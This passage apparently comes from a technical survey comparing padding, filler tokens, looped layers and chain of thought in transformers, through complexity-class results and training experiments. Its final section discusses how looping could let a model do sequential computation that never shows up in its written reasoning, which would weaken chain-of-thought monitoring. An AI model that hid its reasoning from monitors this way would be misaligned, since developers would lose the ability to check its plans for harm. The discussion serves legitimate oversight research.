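For models with $O(\log n)$-bit numbers, they showed that padding reaches TC$^0$, using a different proof from Merrill and Sabharwal's. Each padding token represents a gate or a wire of the circuit, and the positional encodings, which depend on the input length, describe how these connect. But they could not prove that unpadded models are weaker. Simulating a transformer takes at least $n^2$ wires, since attention connects every pair of positions, while the best known lower bounds for TC$^0$ circuits are only slightly more than linear in $n$. Svete and colleagues conjecture that a gap exists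 unless every problem in TC$^0$ has circuits below some fixed polynomial size. So the benefit of padding is still a conjecture at the precision that Merrill and Sabharwal assume in their 2025 papers.

London and Kanade offer an experiment in place of a proof. They trained two-layer transformers to compute parity, which is whether a string, here of up to 300 bits, contains an odd number of ones. No model did better than chance when it learned only from the final answer, so they also trained each model to produce intermediate results. For the model with $n$ pause tokens, these were the answers to "are there at least $j$ ones?" for every $j$. An alternating sum of those answers gives the parity: with three ones it is $1 - 1 + 1 - 0 + \cdots = 1$. A standard model, in which each token attends only to earlier tokens, had fallen to chance by 100 bits, while the model with pause tokens did much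 better.

Some of this advantage comes from letting more tokens attend to the whole input, not from extra room. In a standard model, only the last token can attend to the entire string, and pause tokens at the end remove that bottleneck. When London and Kanade let every token attend to the whole input, a model without pause tokens was nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, though adding pause tokens still helped. The standard model also had different intermediate targets, the parity of each prefix, because its earlier tokens couldn't count 1s that came later. The experiment therefore supports a claim about what shallow models can learn, but gives little evidence about what they can express.

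### Precision matters more than width or attention

The exact results assume averaging-hard attention, and other proofs about transformers have often depended on such details. Svete and colleagues varied the assumptions one at a time and found that, with polynomial padding, most of them make no difference. Softmax attention with $O(\log n)$-bit numbers can reproduce averaging-hard attention exactly if the temperature depends on the input length. It is still unknown whether one fixed set of parameters can do this at every length. Using vectors of polynomial width or numbers with polynomially many bits does not increase expressive power.

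There is one minimum requirement. The width of a vector times the number of bits per entry must be at least on the order of $\log n$, because a token needs that much space to name one of $n$ positions. Once a model meets this requirement, only its depth and its precision matter:

| Depth | Constant precision | Precision of $\log n$ bits or more |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | AC$^0$ | TC$^0$ |
| $O(\log^d n)$ looping, $d \ge 1$ | AC$^d$ | TC$^d$ |

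AC$^d$ is TC$^d$ without majority gates. A model with constant precision loses these gates because it can no longer count. An average over $n$ tokens can take about $n$ different values, which a fixed number of bits cannot distinguish. At fixed depth, this makes the model provably weaker. With looping, the loss is limited because AC$^{d+1}$ contains TC$^d$, so a low-precision model can compensate by increasing its number of rounds by a factor of $\log n$. Both columns converge to NC as $d$ grows.

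Only the numbers that pass through the model need the extra bits, so engineers can compress the stored weights without giving up TC$^0$. But these theorems assume fixed-point arithmetic, and Svete and colleagues warn that the upper bounds may not hold for the floating-point numbers that most models use.

### How many padding tokens real problems need

"Polynomial padding" covers $n^2$ tokens as well as $n^{20}$, and the general theorems do not establish which a given problem requires. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* gives specific figures for context-free languages, the standard model of nested syntax. Parsing means determining whether a grammatical category, such as "expression", can produce the stretch of the string between two positions. To finish in $O(\log n)$ rounds, the algorithm repeatedly cuts the parse tree at a node that leaves pieces of at most half its size. Some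 pieces then have a hole where the algorithm removed a subtree, so describing them takes four positions. Trying every way to cut such a piece adds two more positions, which makes $n^6$ combinations.

Unambiguous grammars, in which every string has at most one parse, are cheaper. The algorithm can work upward from single symbols without keeping competing parses apart. This reduces the padding to $n^3$ but raises the number of rounds to $O(\log^2 n)$. If each rule also contains at most one category on its right-hand side, as in a grammar for palindromes, $n^2$ tokens and $O(\log n)$ rounds suffice. Ignoring constant factors, one million padding tokens would allow the following lengths:

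| Grammar | Padding | Rounds | Longest string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free | $n^6$ | $O(\log n)$ | 10 symbols |
| Unambiguous | $n^3$ | $O(\log^2 n)$ | 100 symbols |
| Unambiguous, one category per rule | $n^2$ | $O(\log n)$ | 1,000 symbols |

These counts assume that some attention heads can look at later tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that an ordinary language model can simulate such heads with $n$ times as much padding. The limits then drop to about 7, 31 and 100 symbols. For general context-free parsing, at least, the known construction shows only what is possible in principle.

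The training experiments used far less padding and produced modest gains. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* compares three kinds of model: fixed-depth, looped, and looped with padding proportional to the input length. It reports the best of five runs for each. On palindromes, their accuracy was 68%, 67% and 72%, respectively. On Boolean formulas with operators written after their arguments, it was 67%, 75% and 75%, consistent with the proof that such formulas need no padding. Across six languages, adding padding to a looped model changed accuracy by −1 to +5 percentage points.

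### Filler tokens in large models

Some larger models benefit from filler without any special training, although Pfau and colleagues expected the language models of 2024 to gain little from it and earlier tests on commercial models had found no benefit. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, this raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, from 31% to 61%, and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. Gains on other tasks were smaller. DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24% when it had to recall two facts and add them, and another large model, Qwen 3, improved slightly on one task and not at all on addition. The filler had to come after the question, because the model cannot use filler tokens to process a question that comes after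 them.

Brauer and colleagues also studied what the model computes at the padding tokens. They decoded the model's internal vectors as though each were its final output, which reveals intermediate values such as the first unknown in a system of equations. Without padding, these values appear one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots as padding, they appear in the same order of layers but are spread across the dots. The theory leads one to expect this, since padding adds no sequential steps. In a written chain of thought, each value instead appears just before the model writes it down. When Brauer and colleagues copied the dots' internal states from one problem into another, the model's answer often changed, so the model does rely on those states.

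The amounts of filler are small compared with those in the proofs. Accuracy levels off after at most a few hundred filler tokens and then declines. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, can also write the filler itself. It followed the instruction to do so in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%. But a model that writes its own filler produces it one token at a time, so it loses the speed advantage of padding.

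## More layers or more generated tokens: the comparison up to late 2026

A transformer whose depth grows with $\log n$ can recognize every regular language and, with padding tokens, solve graph connectivity. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth transformer that generates on the order of $\log n$ chain-of-thought tokens is still limited to TC$^0$, so under the usual conjectures it can solve neither problem. They conclude that adding depth is more efficient than generating more chain-of-thought tokens, but the theorem covers only chains this short.

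### Why a logarithmic chain adds no power

The proof of Theorem 4 is a counting argument. (Li and colleagues had already obtained the result in 2024.) If the vocabulary has $k$ tokens, the number of possible chains of length $c\log_2 n$ is

$$k^{\,c\log_2 n} = n^{\,c\log_2 k},$$

which is polynomial in $n$. A circuit can therefore try all of them at once:

1. For each possible chain and each token in it, one part of the circuit simulates the transformer on the input and the tokens before that point.
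2. It checks whether the transformer would generate the token that comes next in the chain.
3. Exactly one chain passes every check, because the transformer always picks the token with the highest score. The circuit outputs the answer that follows this chain.

By the 2023 upper bound, each simulation has fixed depth. They all run side by side, so the whole circuit has fixed depth too.

With 1,024 input symbols, a chain of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of four, there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ chains to check, or $n^2$. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{50}$, or roughly $n^{16.6}$. That is still polynomial, but no one could build a circuit to check that many chains. So the theorem doesn't imply that ten written tokens are useless to a real model.

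The same trick does not work for looping. A chain of $c\log n$ tokens carries only $O(\log n)$ bits from its first pass to its last, whereas a loop carries forward a vector at each of the $n$ positions. The number of possible combinations of these vectors grows faster than any polynomial in $n$.

### A loop does more work than a generated token

This difference also makes a one-for-one comparison of loops and tokens misleading. Each run of the loop updates every token in the input, whereas generating a token adds one position and reuses the stored results for the earlier ones.

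For a string of 1,024 symbols, the looped construction for regular languages needs $8 \cdot 10 + 9 = 89$ layers in a single pass. The chain-of-thought construction needs 1,025 sequential passes, which is more than eleven times as many sequential steps even if each pass has only one layer.

The looped model gives the answer sooner, but it doesn't necessarily do less total work. It updates 1,025 vectors in each of its 89 layers, or about 91,000 in all. A chain-of-thought model with $d$ layers updates about 2,050 vectors per layer, counting the input and the chain, so it does less work than the looped model if it has 44 layers or fewer.

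In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) defend counting steps because they expect a loop and a generated token to take about the same time. Generating a token takes little arithmetic, but the hardware spends much of the time fetching stored vectors from memory. A loop does more arithmetic and keeps the processors busier. Their expectation seems reasonable for inputs of moderate length, but it cannot hold for the connectivity construction, where each loop may have to process millions of padding tokens.

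### How long a chain has to be

Theorem 4 shows only that a useful chain must grow faster than $\log n$. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved much higher minimums in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, without relying on any conjecture about complexity classes. For parity, the middle digit of a product and the median of a list, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input length. For reachability in a directed graph with $|V|$ vertices and $|E|$ edges, it must grow at least in proportion to $|E|\log|V|$, and a chain that carries out a breadth-first search achieves this minimum.

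The proof assumes *unique hard attention*, in which each attention head copies from a single position. Amiri and colleagues show that fixing some of the input bits can make every vector in the model depend on only a few of the remaining bits. A short chain then depends on few bits in total. Fixing those too determines the whole chain and the answer, while most of the input can still vary. A short chain therefore cannot compute parity, because flipping any one bit changes the parity.

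These minimums do not apply to the model in Theorem 4. A fixed-depth transformer with averaging-hard attention can count the ones in a string and, by the division lemma, determine whether the count is even, so it can compute parity without a chain. The bounds are also for the worst case, not the typical input. They do fit what happens in training, where transformers struggle with parity on long strings unless they learn from written steps. When Amiri and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 500 bits and kept only every $k$-th step of the chain, the models succeeded up to about $k = 3$. Replacing the steps with filler dots helped far less.

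A second comparison uses the reachability chain on a graph with 128 vertices and 1,000 edges. Ignoring constant factors, the chain needs 7,000 tokens. The looped construction needs 32 layers and about 2.1 million padding tokens. If the chain-of-thought model also has 32 layers, the looped model takes about 1/7,000 as many sequential steps but updates roughly 100 times as many vectors.

### Where longer chains overtake looping

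In July 2025, Merrill gave a tutorial on these methods at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. According to the seminar's report, *Theory of Neural Language Models*, edited by Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues, Merrill concluded that chain of thought adds power but takes many steps and gives up parallelism. Padding keeps the parallelism but does not go beyond TC$^0$, while looping adds power with few steps and stays relatively parallel.

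| Method | Problems it can solve | Sequential time | Processed in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial padding | Exactly TC$^0$ | Fixed number of layers | All tokens |
| $O(\log n)$ loops | All regular languages, nothing beyond TC$^1$ | $O(\log n)$ layers | All tokens |
| $O(\log^d n)$ loops and polynomial padding, $d \ge 1$ | Exactly TC$^d$ | $O(\log^d n)$ layers | All tokens |
| Chain of $O(\log n)$ tokens | Nothing beyond TC$^0$ | $O(\log n)$ passes | Input only |
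| Chain of about $n$ tokens | All regular languages and more | About $n$ passes | Input only |
| Chain of polynomial length | Exactly P | Polynomially many passes | Input only |

As the last row shows, a polynomially long chain of thought can solve P-complete problems, such as evaluating a circuit or checking whether a set of if-then rules (Horn clauses) is consistent. A transformer with $\log^d n$ loops cannot solve these problems unless NC = P.

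*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) shows that a looped model can simulate a chain of thought, using one loop for each generated token, so the added power does not depend on writing the steps down. Polynomially many loops are therefore also enough to solve every problem in P, but looping that many times is no longer faster than generating tokens.

A working group at Dagstuhl that included Merrill and Sabharwal studied chains of between $\log n$ and $n$ tokens and found that, for any fixed $c$, some P-complete problem needs only $n^{1/c}$ tokens. For $c = 2$, one can start with a hard problem that a chain of $m$ tokens can solve on inputs of length $m$, and append meaningless symbols until the input has length $n = m^2$. The problem is as hard as before, but the chain now has only $\sqrt{n}$ tokens. The example is artificial, but it shows that a chain much shorter than its input can solve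 a problem that $\log^d n$ loops cannot, unless NC = P.

Chains of $\log^k n$ tokens are harder to classify. The working group showed that $\log^2 n$ tokens are enough to add $n$ numbers of $\log n$ bits each, but this problem is already in TC$^0$. Xu and Sato prove an upper limit by cutting the chain into blocks of $\log n$ tokens and using the argument of Theorem 4 to replace each block with a fixed-depth circuit. That leaves $\log^{k-1} n$ blocks in sequence, so the chain solves only problems in TC$^{k-1}$, while $\log^k n$ loops solve every problem in TC$^k$. If these classes differ, looping is strictly more powerful than generating tokens for the same number of steps. Xu and Sato's proof allows different weights for each input length and vectors that grow polynomially wide, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal keep both fixed.

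### Sampling as an advantage of written chains

The theorems so far assume that the model always generates its highest-scoring token. Real models usually sample, and Xu and Sato show that sampling can help. One of their examples is estimating how many assignments satisfy a logical formula made of ANDs joined by ORs. A good randomized algorithm exists for this, but no comparable deterministic one is known. A sampled chain can run the randomized algorithm because each token adds fresh randomness. In Xu and Sato's looped model, only the output tokens are random, not the hidden steps that lead to them.

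The result assumes that some counting problems of this kind have efficient randomized approximations but no efficient deterministic ones. This assumption is less secure than TC$^0$ ≠ NC$^1$, because many complexity theorists expect that deterministic algorithms can match randomized ones with at most a polynomial slowdown, which would make it false. The advantage also depends on how Xu and Sato define the looped model, since a designer could give the model randomness by filling the padding tokens with random bits.

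Xu and Sato trained small models on four problems that parallelize well. The table gives accuracy for selected numbers of loops and chain-of-thought tokens:

| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 group elements | 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Connectivity, 32 vertices | 95.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 88.2% | 100% |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 48.2% | 82.5% |
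| Edit distance between strings | 72.9% | 86.2% | 90.7% | 87.5% | 94.8% |

The first row closely matches the theory, since merging 64 elements in pairs takes $\log_2 64 = 6$ rounds. The looped models need fewer steps on every task, but six loops over 64 positions update more vectors than a chain of 32 tokens. When Xu and Sato tested random sampling of graph colourings, the chain-of-thought model came closer to the uniform distribution, while the looped model repeatedly produced colourings from a smaller set.

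### What trained looped language models gain

In the theorems, the number of loops grows with the input's length. But a trained model that runs the same number of loops on every input is a fixed-depth transformer, so on long enough inputs it has the same TC$^0$ limit as any other. Looping can give such a model more depth for the same number of parameters.

Two models brought the idea to a larger scale in 2025. Huginn, from Geiping and colleagues, has the same layout as Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, which has a version with 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and another with 2.6 billion in 48. Both run the whole stack four times, for totals of 96 and 192 layers, and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens.

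Zhu and colleagues compared the smaller version with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters. Ouro scored higher on the mathematics test MATH500 (82.4% to 59.6%) and on grade-school problems (78.9% to 72.9%). It scored lower on MMLU (67.4% to 73.2%), a test that depends more on factual knowledge.

This greatly reduces the number of parameters but not the computation per token, because four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take more arithmetic than one pass through 4 billion. Training Ouro, however, took less than half as much arithmetic as training Qwen3 by a rough count, since Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens. But the two models learned from different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of looping.

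A smaller experiment by Zhu and colleagues does control for computation. The model has to evaluate expressions such as $(a \times b) + c$ modulo 23 without writing intermediate steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a 3-layer block run four times got 92.2% right. An ordinary 12-layer model, which does the same amount of computation, got 34.8%. A 6-layer block run twice got only 35.1%, so the gain depends heavily on the block size and number of runs. In a separate test, looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Looping seems to help a model combine facts, but not store more of them.

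For ordinary text, looping has a measurable cost. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with the same total depth of 20 layers but with one, two, four or eight runs of the middle block. They fitted an effective parameter count,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{0.46}\,N_{\text{rec}},$$

where $N_{\text{once}}$ counts the parameters that the model uses once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ counts those in the loop, and $r$ is the number of runs. With an exponent of 1, looping a block would be as good as adding new layers. With 0 it would add nothing. At 0.46, four runs make the looped parameters worth about 1.9 times their number. A looped model with 410 million parameters then predicts text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but costs as much to train as one with a billion.

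The exponent depends on how the model is trained and built. Computing gradients only for the last few loops, a common shortcut, lowers it to 0.38. Adding parallel streams that carry information between loops raises it to 0.65. *Truncate or Not?* (October 2026) reports that models with two fully trained loops nearly match the best ordinary models at equal compute, with substantially fewer parameters.

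According to Schwethelm and colleagues, earlier comparisons at equal compute found that looped models do worse than ordinary ones at predicting text and recalling facts, but match or beat them on reasoning. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of depth. On simple reasoning tasks, extra depth from looping raised accuracy 1.19 times as fast as extra depth from new layers. These results are some evidence that looping improves reasoning at equal compute, but they come mostly from small models and synthetic tasks, and they do not compare looping with longer chains of thought.

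Running a model for more loops than it trained with does not extend its abilities as the theory would suggest. After finetuning on reasoning examples, the larger Ouro model solved 70.3% of problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with three loops, 64.7% with four and 39.0% with eight. Zhu and colleagues had begun training with eight loops, but switched to four after training became unstable. *Parcae* (April 2026), which compares models at fixed parameter counts, also finds that the gains from extra loops at test time level off.

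Looping has not replaced written reasoning either. The finetuned Ouro models still write out their reasoning, running the loops for each token. Reinforcement learning, a standard way to improve written reasoning, did not raise their scores significantly. Zhu and colleagues blame this partly on software for fast text generation, which cannot handle a number of loops that varies from token to token.

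### What loops could hide from a reader

Developers read chains of thought partly to check how a model reached its answer and whether it is planning something harmful. If a fixed-depth model has to write out any long sequential computation, its text should contain some trace of that computation. The complexity results partly support this idea for long inputs, if the usual conjectures hold. Looping layers weakens the idea because the model can do more of the sequential work between one token and the next.

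Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, show exactly how many generated tokens looping can replace. They start from a transformer that simulates a Turing machine by generating a token for each step of an intermediate machine, whose memory consists of queues. Their looped version performs $L$ of these steps inside the loop before it generates a token. With $L = 3$, it might write down the machine's state only after steps 6, 9 and 12. A computation of a million of these steps would generate a million tokens without looping and 10,000 with $L = 100$.

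The total number of sequential steps and the total memory stay the same, and only the visible part shrinks. The tokens the construction generates are machine states rather than sentences. The construction also requires $L$ to stay within a bound set by the machine's memory, and it assumes that the input is already in the model's stored vectors in a special arrangement.

Zhou and Lu conjecture that in practical models, too, the number of visible tokens may not measure how much sequential computation took place, but they report no experiment. They also suspect that hidden computation of this kind would be hard to learn, because ordinary next-token training gives no direct feedback on it.

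One result from Ouro suggests that current models do not work this way. In Zhou and Lu's construction, each loop reads what the same loop stored at earlier tokens, so every loop needs its own memory. When Zhu and colleagues kept only the last loop's memory while the model generated text, accuracy on grade-school problems hardly changed, from 78.92% to 78.85%, and MATH500 fell by two points. Ouro's intermediate loops therefore seem to pass little information from one generated token to the next. However, sharing memory between loops while the model processed the prompt lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

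Zhu and colleagues argue that looping could make reasoning more faithful, because Ouro's intermediate states agree better with its final answers than a written chain of thought does. Ouro can produce a prediction after each of its four loops, so a monitor could compare them. But predictions can agree with the final answer without explaining it, and a reader would learn much less about the model's reasons from four successive guesses at the next token than from an honest written argument.
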